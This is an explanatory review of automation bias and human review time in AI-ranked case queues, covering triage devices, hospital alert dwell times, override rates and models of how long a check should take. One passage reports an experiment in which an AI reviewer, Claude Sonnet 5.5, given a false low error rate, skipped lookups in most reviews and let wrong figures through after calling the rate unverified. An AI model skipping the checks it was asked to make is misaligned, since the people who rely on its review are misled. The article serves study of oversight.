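# Human review time and automation bias when AI systems rank cases for review

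## What happens when a machine ranks cases for people to check

Software scores or sorts a large number of cases, which are items awaiting a human decision, and a person examines them and decides. Hospitals use this arrangement for X-rays and drug orders, insurers for claims, and public agencies for benefit files. The person is there partly to catch the software's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, lists mandatory human oversight among the most commonly proposed safeguards.

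The safeguard's effectiveness depends on what the reviewer does when the machine is wrong. Researchers have studied this since the 1990s, often by measuring review time and the override rate. Review time is how long a person spends on one case before deciding. The override rate is the share of alerts or recommendations that the reviewer rejects or dismisses. Neither a review time of a few seconds nor an override rate near zero is enough on its own to prove that nobody is really checking, though critics of a system often treat them as proof.

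### From score to decision

A learned ranking uses a statistical model, fitted to past cases, to score each new one. For example, a program might analyse a chest X-ray and give a score of 0.83 for how likely it is that the lung has collapsed. Many older systems instead apply a fixed rule, such as showing a warning for any two drugs on a list of dangerous pairs, regardless of the patient. Other software makes a single suggestion about the case on the screen, such as a diagnosis, without comparing that case with the rest of the queue. Much of the evidence on timing comes from fixed rules and much of the evidence on errors from single suggestions, so a finding about one kind of system may not hold for another.

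A score's usefulness also depends on the outcome its developers chose to predict. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. The developers used past health spending to stand in for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill patients who are not Black, the program picked too few Black patients, a fault that a nurse looking at one patient's score could not see. When the auditors simulated a score based on illness instead, the Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

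Next, somebody sets a threshold, and the system flags each case whose score passes it. A lower threshold flags more of the cases that have the condition sought, but also more that don't. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that get flagged, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition. Both can be low at once. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ran in hundreds of American hospitals before any outsider had evaluated it. According to Sánchez, a later check on 38,455 hospital stays found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

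The score then determines where the case goes, often to a place in a ranked worklist, which is a queue that the software has ordered or grouped by score. A reviewer opens the case, looks at the evidence and either accepts the machine's output or overrides it. Reviewers may see the output before the evidence or only afterwards. A review done without seeing the output is called an unaided reading, and experiments need one for comparison. Except in a few autonomous systems, the reviewer makes the final decision.

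### A sorted queue, an interrupting flag and a filter

In a sorted queue, people read every case, and the software changes only the order. The US Food and Drug Administration wrote this condition into the definition of one category of medical device, which it created in February 2018. Its order in the Federal Register, FDA (2020), added the category to the permanent regulations as "radiological computer aided triage and notification". The rule, which FindLaw reproduces, specifies that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and that ordinary care remains the default for all cases. The device also may not point to a particular spot in the image. A wrongly low score in such a queue makes the patient wait longer, but the diagnosis is missed only if the radiologist also fails to see the problem.

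An interrupting flag breaks into other work. The same American rule allows for this, since the device it covers notifies a named list of clinicians that an urgent image is waiting. Such flags can speed up treatment. Sánchez summarises a trial at four stroke centres in which automatic detection of a blocked brain artery, together with group messaging, brought forward the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes among 243 treated patients. Pop-up warnings on drug orders are the more common form of interrupting flag. Hospital computers record the alert dwell time, which runs from when the pop-up appears to when it is dismissed. This is narrower than review time, because a doctor may have thought about the drug combination well before the pop-up appeared.

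Some products fall between the two. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage marks chest X-rays on which it detects air or fluid around the lung. The clearance text that Innolitics has posted describes it as passive, meaning that it sends no alert and doesn't reorder the queue or remove anything from it. The radiologist sees a mark in the list and chooses whether to open that image first. The entry for lesion software in FDA's *Product Classification* covers any device that "identifies or prioritizes" urgent images, so it could include products that only mark images as well as those that reorder the list.

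A filter removes low-scoring cases from human view. The nearest medical example is an autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for damage to the retina. Sánchez reports that in a trial of 900 people, it reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% (the share of healthy people it correctly cleared), with no specialist re-reading the images at the point of care. At that sensitivity, about one in eight patients with the disease gets a false all-clear, and specialists can't catch the error because they never see the case.

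Public agencies can use AI in ways that fall between sorting a queue and filtering it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, a legal paper on government decisions, describes triage systems that determine the type or quality of human judgement a case receives. An agency might send high-risk benefit files to an investigator and low-risk ones to a clerk who approves them in bulk. A person handles every file, as in a sorted queue, but the low-risk files get almost as little scrutiny as if a filter had removed them.

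### How the idea of automation bias arose

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, and so checking other evidence too little. The concept comes from aviation. Manufacturers had handed more of flying to computers to reduce human error, and psychologists working with NASA suspected that the computers were also creating new errors. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguished commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice from a machine, from omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out.

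Skitka tested for both with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Over eight sessions, they had to respond to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid did not announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

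The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six means 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right most of the time. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. So people can rely too heavily on a machine even when they underestimate it. The aid dealt with one event at a time and ranked nothing, so the experiment tested only single suggestions.

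In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots on simulated flights in computerised cockpits. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, though the researchers found this pattern only in an after-the-fact analysis. Pilots also tended to "remember" instrument readings that would have confirmed the computer's message but had never appeared, which is a reason for caution with any study that asks reviewers how carefully they check. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, takes its formal definition of automation bias from Mosier's group, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental short cut).

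Medical researchers took up the idea as hospitals bought software that advises on diagnoses and prescriptions. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 papers from several fields, focusing on healthcare. They noted that most studies found better overall performance with such software but often overlooked the new errors that came with it. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes their conclusion that the bias is "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". Evidence from government offices came much later.

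*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people stop catching errors when a system has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, or when they are near the end of a shift.

### Ten thousand invented cases

An invented example illustrates these errors. Of 10,000 cases, 60 have the condition sought, so the base rate, or share of all cases with the condition, is 0.6%. The system flags 150 cases, and 24 of those have it.

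| Group | Cases | True | Not true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 24 | 126 | 16% |
| Unflagged | 9,850 | 36 | 9,814 | 0.37% |
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 9,940 | 0.6% |

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true, is 16%. A flagged case is about 44 times as likely to be true as an unflagged one, so the ranking is informative. But 36 of the 60 true cases are still in the unflagged pile.

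A hurried reviewer can make two opposite mistakes with the flagged cases. The first is to accept every flag, which produces 126 commission errors, such as recalling healthy people for tests or refusing honest claims. The second is to notice that about five in six flags are false and start dismissing them all, which misses the 24 true cases. This second mistake is alert fatigue, reduced attention to alerts after many irrelevant ones. It comes from giving the machine's output too little weight, whereas automation bias comes from giving it too much. The remedies also differ, since fewer false alerts would help a tired reviewer but might make a trusting one even more trusting. The override rate is 0% for a reviewer who accepts every flag and 100% for one who dismisses them all. A reviewer who made no mistakes would override 126 of the 150 flags, or 84%, so a rate that high is not in itself a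 sign of alert fatigue.

Among the unflagged cases, haste leads to omission errors. A reviewer who passes all 9,850 after a glance misses 36 true cases and is right 99.63% of the time. Daily experience doesn't correct the habit, because only about one in 274 unflagged cases is a true case, compared with about one in six flagged cases. Two sources suggest that automation bias is strong in this situation. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* mentions reports that the bias is greatest when a machine advises that a case is normal, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites Heudel and colleagues as finding that it is more pronounced when the condition is rare. Both papers report other people's findings, and neither tested a ranked worklist.

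What happens to the 36 cases depends on the design. In a sorted queue, they are near the back, where an attentive reviewer can still find them. If the software only interrupts people about flagged cases, the 36 get the same attention they would in routine work. If it filters out unflagged cases, the 36 are permanently removed from review. Filtering is tempting because, at one minute a case, the flagged group takes two and a half hours to read and the unflagged group takes 164 hours. How long each check should take is a separate calculation that depends on the cost of each mistake and of the reviewer's time.

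### When following the machine is reasonable

Relying on a machine's output is appropriate when people give it the weight its accuracy deserves, and becomes over-reliance when they give it more. The two can look identical from outside, because the same habit produces good results when the software is right and bad ones when it is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both effects in an experiment with medication alerts shown order by order. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no alerts, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. If those two effects simply averaged out, and every error counted the same, the support would have to be wrong about 40% of the time before prescribers were better off without it. But errors differ in severity, and the experimenters classed most of the missed ones as serious and some as potentially lethal.

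Sánchez distinguishes calibrated from uncalibrated reliance by how the reviewer reasons. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms a view first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the clinician's judgement is anchored to the output, and they defer to it when they disagree. The review proposes these as two ends of a scale, but nobody has measured where clinicians fall on it. Calibration also requires knowing how accurate the system is, which is difficult in practice. A doctor who sees sepsis alerts one patient at a time cannot work out that 88% of them are false, let alone how many sepsis episodes triggered no alert.

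A short review says little about whether the reviewer judged the case independently. The case may be easy, and an experienced reader may need only seconds to recognise a normal image. The machine may also be accurate enough to justify a lighter check. In the MASAI trial, a Swedish study of AI-supported breast screening that Sánchez reviews, screen-reading workload fell by 44% while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A long review doesn't prove independence either, because a reviewer can spend the extra minutes looking for reasons to agree with the machine.

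A high agreement rate is just as ambiguous. In the invented example, the system is right about 9,838 of the 10,000 cases, so a flawless reviewer would agree with it 98.4% of the time, and a reviewer who approved everything unread would agree 100% of the time. An auditor who saw only an agreement rate of 99% could not tell which of the two the office more closely resembled. The two reviewers differ only on the 162 cases the system got wrong (126 false flags and 36 misses), and the auditor needs the right answers from another source to find those cases.

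Evidence of automation bias therefore has to come from comparing reviewers' readings of cases where the machine was wrong with unaided readings of the same cases. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell an omission error from a problem that was hard to see. It also helps to record checking as well as time, because ten seconds spent opening a drug reference and ten seconds spent looking at an alert look the same in a time log. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, recorded checking for drug orders, where it involves observable actions such as opening a drug reference, and found that less verification was associated with more errors.

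## How much time a review should take: models of checking and workload

The time available for each case depends first on the number of cases. A radiologist with six hours (21,600 seconds) to read 600 images has an average of 36 seconds for each. Suppose software marks 342 of the images as normal and the radiologist spends 16 seconds on each of those, which is close to what researchers have measured in such a setting. That leaves 16,128 seconds for the other 258 images, or about 62.5 seconds each. Ranking has moved time from images that looked safe to images that looked suspicious without lengthening the working day. Whether this helps depends on how accurately the software separates the two groups.

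*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, states that, in general, the number of cases multiplied by the time a proper review takes must not exceed the time the reviewers have. If a proper review of an image took 60 seconds, 600 images would need 10 hours, and the radiologist would have only 6. The radiologist would have to leave some images unread or read each one more hastily. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions reduced the hours that examiners had for each application. The examiners then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The examiners weren't checking a machine's output, so this is evidence only about the effect of time per case.

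An office whose reviewers are rushed may not notice that they are missing more errors, because it records only the errors they catch. Suppose 12 of 600 machine outputs are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors record about ten and miss about two. If haste lowers their catch rate to 40%, they record about five and miss about seven, so the number of recorded errors halves even though the number of missed errors triples.

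Ranking also moves waiting time between patients. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), from researchers at the FDA, uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to compare average waits with and without triage software. It finds that the software is most useful in busy, short-staffed departments, since urgent images hardly wait in quiet ones. But if every reading takes equally long, the time saved for flagged patients is added to the waits of the others. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the approach to departments that run several such devices at once, and estimates both delays and savings for different groups of patients. The 2023 model takes radiologists' reading rates as given, so it doesn't show how long a reading should last.

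### The best length for a single check

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A machine's output is wrong with probability p, and missing the error costs L. A check of t seconds catches an error, if there is one, with probability 1 − exp(−t/T). T describes how slowly the reviewer finds errors: a check of T seconds catches 63% of them and a check of 2T seconds catches 86%. Each second of checking costs c. The expected cost of a check is therefore

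ct + pL exp(−t/T)

One more second adds c to the first term and takes (pL/T) exp(−t/T) off the second. That saving is largest at the start and shrinks as the check goes on, because the reviewer has probably found the error by then if there was one. The reviewer should stop when the saving has fallen to c, which happens at

t = T ln(pL/(cT))

If pL is below cT, even the first second costs more than it saves and the best check lasts zero seconds.

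In this example, T is 20 seconds and a missed error is as bad as losing 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, of the reviewer's time. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, the best check lasts 32 seconds and catches 80% of the errors. If it is wrong less than 0.2% of the time, the reviewer shouldn't check at all.

So a reviewer can do everything right and still miss errors. In the earlier invented example, 36 true cases were hidden among 9,850 unflagged ones. With the same T and the same loss from a miss, L, the best check of each unflagged case lasts 12 seconds and finds only 16 of the 36. Finding more would take reviewer time worth more than the losses it would prevent. Anyone who thinks 20 misses is too many is arguing for a higher L.

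### The cost of over-trust

Now suppose the machine is wrong 1% of the time but the reviewer believes the figure is 0.5%. The reviewer stops at 18 seconds and catches 60% of the errors. Over 10,000 outputs, the reviewer spends 39 fewer hours checking than someone who knew the true rate, but misses 40 errors instead of 20. The 20 extra errors take up 56 hours, so the office loses 17 hours overall, although the reviewer looks more productive in its time log.

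An auditor could not detect the over-trust from the 18 seconds alone. A reviewer who knows the true error rate also stops at 18 seconds if a missed error does half as much harm. A reviewer with 1,200 cases in six hours has 18 seconds for each, whatever they believe about the machine. A more skilled reviewer, with T at 10 seconds instead of 20, should stop at 23 seconds and would catch 90% of the errors, so a shorter check can also be better. To call a review too short, an auditor needs to know the machine's error rate, how much harm a missed error does and how quickly that reviewer finds errors.

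The auditor also needs to decide whose losses count. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. They suggest the same exponential curve for detection. Their worker has no biases and maximises their own payoff, but the employer loses more from a failure than the worker does. In the illustration, a reviewer who bears half the loss from a miss will rationally stop at 18 seconds when the employer would want 32. Huang and colleagues also find that a small difference in checking ability can abruptly move a worker from checking AI output to accepting it unchecked, or back to doing the task by hand. Reviewers of a ranked worklist seldom get to choose whether to use the machine, so this part of the model fits them less well.

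Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the cost of over-trust for people who check AI drafts. The paper takes its detection curve from a 1946 US Navy report on search by B. O. Koopman, and adds the time needed to repair an error. It assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work and that the worker decides in advance how long to check. In its main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs ten hours. A worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes per task by the clock. After adding the cost of the extra errors, the worker is 33.5 minutes worse off. Distrusting the AI by the same factor costs only about 7 minutes. (The 33.5 minutes applies when more than about 8.5% of drafts contain an error; below that, the loss is smaller.)

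Under this model of checking, a more accurate AI doesn't at first lead to fewer missed errors, because a well-informed worker checks for less time as the error rate falls, and the two changes cancel out. In Lijo's example, the worker misses an error in about 0.85% of drafts whether the AI is wrong 5% of the time or 50%. Fewer errors get through only once the AI is wrong less than 0.85% of the time, when the worker should stop checking. To show with 95% confidence that an AI has reached that level, somebody would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

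Lijo also reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got it right. Those with GPT-4 and no training took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% got it right. Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes. The consultants with GPT-4 may have been faster and more often wrong because they trusted it too much, or because participants in an experiment lose little by making a mistake. Lijo acknowledges that the published data can't separate these two explanations.

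The only new experiment in the paper used AI reviewers, not people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, checked AI-drafted briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. Some briefs had one wrong figure that Lijo had planted. The model could look up lines in the filings, and its instructions said to count each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. The formula predicts a gradual increase in checking.

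Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. All the missed errors came from reviews in which it never opened a line that would have exposed them. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference, because in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. These results fit the prediction that over-trust works by reducing effort. But the reviewer was a model following costs written into its instructions, and a person in an office has no such instructions.

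### What a queue does to the checking threshold

In the illustration, the cost of a second is fixed. In a busy office, it rises as the queue grows because it includes the delay to everyone still waiting. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this. Cases arrive at random, and one team with a fixed capacity handles them in turn. The AI drafts an answer, and a reviewer sees some clues to how risky the draft is before deciding whether to check it and for how long. Errors that get through come back later as extra work for the same team. The best checking time follows the formula above, with the cost of delay in place of c. Below a certain chance of error, the reviewer should pass the draft without checking it.

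In one of their examples, the drafts become riskier while cases keep arriving at the same rate. The extra checking and repair work raise the team's load from 50% to 62% of capacity, and the average wait more than doubles. The threshold for checking a draft then rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. By their formula, a draft with a 25% chance of being wrong would get about 26 minutes of review before the change and none after. The team becomes less willing to check a given draft as more of the drafts are wrong, even though nobody in the model is biased or careless.

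In the model, AI can also save time on the average case and still lengthen the queue. In another example, AI cuts the average time spent on a case from 60 minutes to 51. But 15% of the drafts contain an error that gets past review, and repairing one takes more than two hours on average, which holds up the cases behind it. If 0.5 cases arrive an hour, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 cases arrive an hour.

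Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers as examples and did not test the model on real offices. They assume errors are accidental, but a fraudster who learned the threshold could keep a false claim just below it, which is one argument for auditing some cases at random. They also assume that reviewers judge each draft's risk correctly and weigh the interests of everyone in the queue.

People in a laboratory did not manage that balance well. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) analysed a similar problem in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, where someone runs a series of imperfect tests on each customer while others wait. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* tested predictions from a model of this kind on human decision makers. They stopped testing too soon when the queue was short and another test would have caused little delay, and too late when the queue was long. They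 had lower accuracy and more congestion than the best policy would have given. No machine advised them, but the result is a reason to doubt that human reviewers raise and lower their threshold as Bartolucci and Vivo predict. It also means that a light workload may not be enough to make checks thorough.

### An overloaded auditor that still judged well

When time runs short, a reviewer can skip cases or shorten each review. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulated skipping. Separate copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, assessed disaster patients, allocated hospital beds and audited the allocations. The patients came in pairs that were identical except for one attribute, such as nationality or religion, so different outcomes within a pair meant the decision was biased. The auditors could review every case in some runs, but only one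 per step of the simulation in others.

With the limit in place, the share of biased decisions that the auditors reviewed fell from 100% to 65.6%. They judged the decisions they did review about as well as before, catching the bias in 85.7% of them, compared with 81.6% without the limit. But the share of all biased decisions that nobody noticed rose from 18.4% to 43.8%. Arslan then kept the limit but used a fixed rule to move refusals of treatment and decisions whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute to the front of the queue. The auditors then reviewed 91.7% of the biased decisions. The share they caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, though with so few cases the increase could be due to chance.

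The finding about judgement is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that the auditors caught 31 of 38 biased decisions without the limit and 18 of the 21 they reached with it. A 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 21 runs from about 65% to 95%, so a large drop in judgement could have gone undetected. More importantly, the limit applied to the number of reviews, not the length of each one. A person who can see 40 cases waiting may well hurry, but this simulation could not show that because its auditors were models, which do the same work on a case however long the queue is.

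Whether it is better to skip cases or hurry through them all depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with the time spent on a case. The earlier reader with 1,200 equally risky cases and six hours can spend 32 seconds on each of 671 cases and catch 45% of all errors, or spend 18 seconds on every case and catch 59%. Hurrying catches more because the first few seconds of each check are the most productive. But if the first ten seconds of every review go on opening the file and finding the right page, 18-second checks catch only 33% of all errors, while fewer, longer checks catch 38%.

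### Where people depart from the models

The models assume that reviewers spend their time on checks that could reveal the error, but people often don't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. Doubling the time spent on the same checks would do little to reveal such defects. To represent this, a model would need a very large T or a curve that levels off well short of 100%.

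Lijo tested what happens when detection doesn't follow the exponential curve. The formula for the best checking time no longer holds, and neither does the result that better machines leave the number of missed errors unchanged. But whatever the curve's shape, underestimating the error rate never leads someone to check for longer, or miss fewer errors, than they would if they knew the true rate. This prediction still assumes that people adjust their checking to what they believe. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated how reliable their aid was, which should have led them to check the gauges too often. Yet they missed far more of the unannounced events than the students without an aid. A mistaken belief about accuracy therefore can't fully explain automation bias.

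The illustration also assumes that T stays the same as errors become rarer. People miss rare targets more often than common ones when they search images, so T probably rises as p falls. Reviewers might then be worse at finding the errors that remain when the machine is more accurate.

It is also unclear how reviewers would learn p. Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that human moderators usually see only the posts an algorithm sends them, and that their verdicts arrive late when the review queue is congested. Similarly, an office that reviews only flagged cases learns how often its flags are false but almost nothing about the cases it missed.

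Other models lead to different advice. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, assume that the machine's input is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and that human attention is limited. In their model, the machine always improves overall accuracy, but it can increase some kinds of error, such as false positives. It also leads people to put in more effort when time pressure or multitasking constrains them most. Because the model assumes accurate input, it doesn't cover cases where people follow wrong advice.

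*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task while doing others. The best frequency does not depend on the automation's reliability, whereas in the illustration above a reliable machine needs a shorter check. Someone who checks less as the machine's record of reliability grows would therefore seem complacent under the paper's model but sensible under the illustration's.

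## Time logs from alerts in hospital record systems

Hospital record systems log clinicians' clicks automatically, so researchers can time millions of real decisions. Most of these logs cover pop-up alerts triggered by fixed rules. Fewer cover learned risk scores, and the main ones that do come from sepsis warnings. Both kinds of log record clinicians responding to a flag on one patient rather than working through a ranked worklist.

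### What alert dwell time includes and leaves out

Researchers calculate alert dwell time from two timestamps, one for when the alert appears and one for when it closes. An alert that appears at 10:15:04.0 and closes at 10:15:06.4 has a dwell time of 2.4 seconds. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues introduced the measure in *Alert dwell time* (2015) because the existing ways of evaluating prescribing alerts had many limitations.

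Dwell time can overstate attention. If a doctor takes a four-minute phone call while an alert is open, the log counts those four minutes as dwell time. To reduce this error, researchers discard very long times and report medians, which a few unattended alerts hardly change, but neither method removes short interruptions, such as one of ten seconds.

The time an alert stays open can also understate attention, because it leaves out any reading the doctor does in the patient's record after closing the alert. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care doctors did after opening 616 alerts of a kind that doesn't interrupt other work. After 208 of them (34%), the doctor went straight to the patient's record and spent a median of 64 seconds on the alert and record combined in the next five minutes. When doctors did not go to the record, the alert stayed open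 for a median of 15 seconds. Doctors turned to the record after 55% of alerts that recommended a drug and 47% of those that recommended a test, but after only 28% of those that just gave information.

Dwell time also doesn't show what finally happens to the order. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* notes that many physicians who changed an order after an alert later prescribed the same thing again, so the study counted an alert as overridden if the identical prescription reappeared within 48 hours. Physicians may also keep an order at first and change it later. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* followed 11,428 alerts during hospital stays and found that 56% later disappeared. The figure for drug interaction alerts was 81%. Some of these alerts would have disappeared anyway when a course of treatment ended, so not all of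 them show a doctor heeding the warning.

Dwell times are also hard to interpret when alerts recur, because a clinician who postpones the same reminder three times produces three short dwell times, none of which shows the total. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* instead measured handling time per patient visit, with separate averages for reminders that clinicians completed and those they postponed.

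### 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke

The largest dwell-time study comes from Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, analysed 1,226,644 pop-ups that 3,796 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners saw between June 2015 and November 2016. The data came from three hospitals and all of the system's outpatient clinics. They studied the 75 most common alerts and discarded any pop-up that stayed open for more than ten minutes. They left out warnings about drug interactions and duplicate drugs because they could not time them accurately.

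| Measure | Inpatient | Outpatient |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time, all alerts | 2.4 s | 3.6 s |
| Closed in under 2 seconds | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| Closed in under 3 seconds | 67.4% | 38.8% |
| Closed in under 4 seconds | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Median, patient safety alerts | 5.2 s | 5.3 s |
| Median, alerts needing a typed or menu response | 7.1 s | 6.0 s |

(The paper also gives a median of 2.2 seconds for all alerts together, which can't be right because it is lower than both the inpatient and the outpatient medians.)

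Nearly half of these alerts asked for missing information, others concerned billing or forgotten tasks, and only about 4% were patient safety alerts. One common pop-up, which told clinicians to enter a patient's weight before ordering drugs, is 36 words long and would take nine seconds to read at four words a second. The median inpatient dwell time for alerts asking for missing information was 2.1 seconds. Clinicians probably weren't reading such messages to the end, but anyone who had seen one many times would recognise it without reading it. Elias and colleagues accept that some clinicians may have understood an alert and chosen a response in under three seconds. They think many of the closures in under two seconds were habit, though they did not measure what clinicians had read.

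When clinicians closed an alert by changing an order, the median dwell time was only 3.1 seconds for inpatients and 3.4 seconds for outpatients. An auditor who treated every alert closed in under four seconds as ignored would therefore have misclassified many that led to a change.

The longer times for safety alerts are hard to interpret. Clinicians may have thought more about these alerts because they mattered more. But Elias and colleagues point out that the alerts were also rarer, and so less familiar, and more likely to require typing or a changed order. Typing takes time whether or not the clinician is thinking about the patient. The researchers suggest requiring several steps to close critical alerts, which would lengthen dwell times, but they could not test whether longer dwell times were associated with better decisions.

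During the study, Duke introduced an outpatient alert for uncontrolled blood pressure. It asked the clinician to acknowledge the reading and then choose or type an explanation or a planned response. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in each of the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there. The drop could mean that clinicians learned where to click or that they stopped considering the question. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to know whether the chosen responses still suited the patients.

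Alerts took up little of most clinicians' time. Clinicians saw a median of 12 alerts a month, and spent a median of 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts and 28 seconds on outpatient ones. The busiest 5% averaged 169 alerts and 13 minutes a month. Elias and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue is more likely to come from interruption than from lost time. That conclusion is less certain for clinicians who prescribe many drugs, because the study excluded drug-interaction warnings.

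### Why drug-interaction alerts stayed open longer

McDaniel and colleagues measured dwell time for the drug-interaction alerts that Elias and colleagues had to leave out. The median at a children's hospital was 8 seconds, more than three times the inpatient median at Duke. The two sets of alerts differed, so the gap doesn't show that the children's hospital had more careful doctors. An interaction alert names two drugs and a possible harm, and the prescriber may need to think about the dose or an alternative. Most of Duke's pop-ups needed one click, and many were about paperwork. Duke's safety alerts are a closer match, at just over 5 seconds.

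The two hospitals may also have differed in how many alerts each doctor saw, which could affect dwell time. In a student experiment, Baysari (2020) found shorter dwell times among participants who saw more alerts. The cut-off for discarding long times probably explains little of the gap, since it affects averages much more than medians. Given this gap, neither 2.4 nor 8 seconds can be treated as the normal review time, even for fixed-rule pop-ups.

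An alert that clinicians close within seconds can still change treatment. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* evaluated a pop-up about antibiotics for sinus infections, which clinicians took a median of 7 seconds to acknowledge. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% before the alert was introduced to 30% afterwards. Supportive care, which the researchers tracked as a comparison, did not change significantly, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. But the study compared two periods and did not randomise clinicians, and most patients still did not receive the best treatment.

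### Override rates and whether the overrides were right

Clinicians override most drug alerts. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) reports that prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital overrode 69% of 199 observed alerts. Researchers have to check the patients' records to find out whether overrides are mistakes.

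Three studies of fixed-rule drug alerts did some version of this. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in American primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covered alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined "very severe" interaction alerts in a large teaching hospital, where pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and could recommend a change. The last column of the table is the override rate multiplied by the share of reviewed overrides that were judged wrong or prompted a recommendation.

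| Alerts | Override rate | Verdict on the overrides reviewed | Questionable overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, primary care | 60% of 24,849 | 68.2% of 496 appropriate | about 19% |
| Kidney risks, outpatients | 78.2% of 4,120 | 29.4% of 289 appropriate | about 55% |
| Very severe interactions, teaching hospital | 88.2% of 38,409 | Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% | about 3% |

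The alerts with the highest override rate had the smallest share of questionable overrides. The last column is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the reviewed overrides were typical. The primary care sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. The standards for judging overrides also differed, and a pharmacist who made no recommendation had not necessarily judged the override right. Even so, the differences are large enough to show that an override rate can't be used as an error rate.

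Prescribers override some alerts because the fixed rules behind them are faulty. In the teaching hospital, one combination of blood thinners produced about half of the very severe alerts. The software looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored details such as the patient's heart-rhythm readings. Most of the appropriate overrides of kidney alerts involved patients whose kidney function had dipped below a drug's threshold only temporarily or was fluctuating around it. A prescriber who overrides such an alert may have checked the patient more carefully than the software did.

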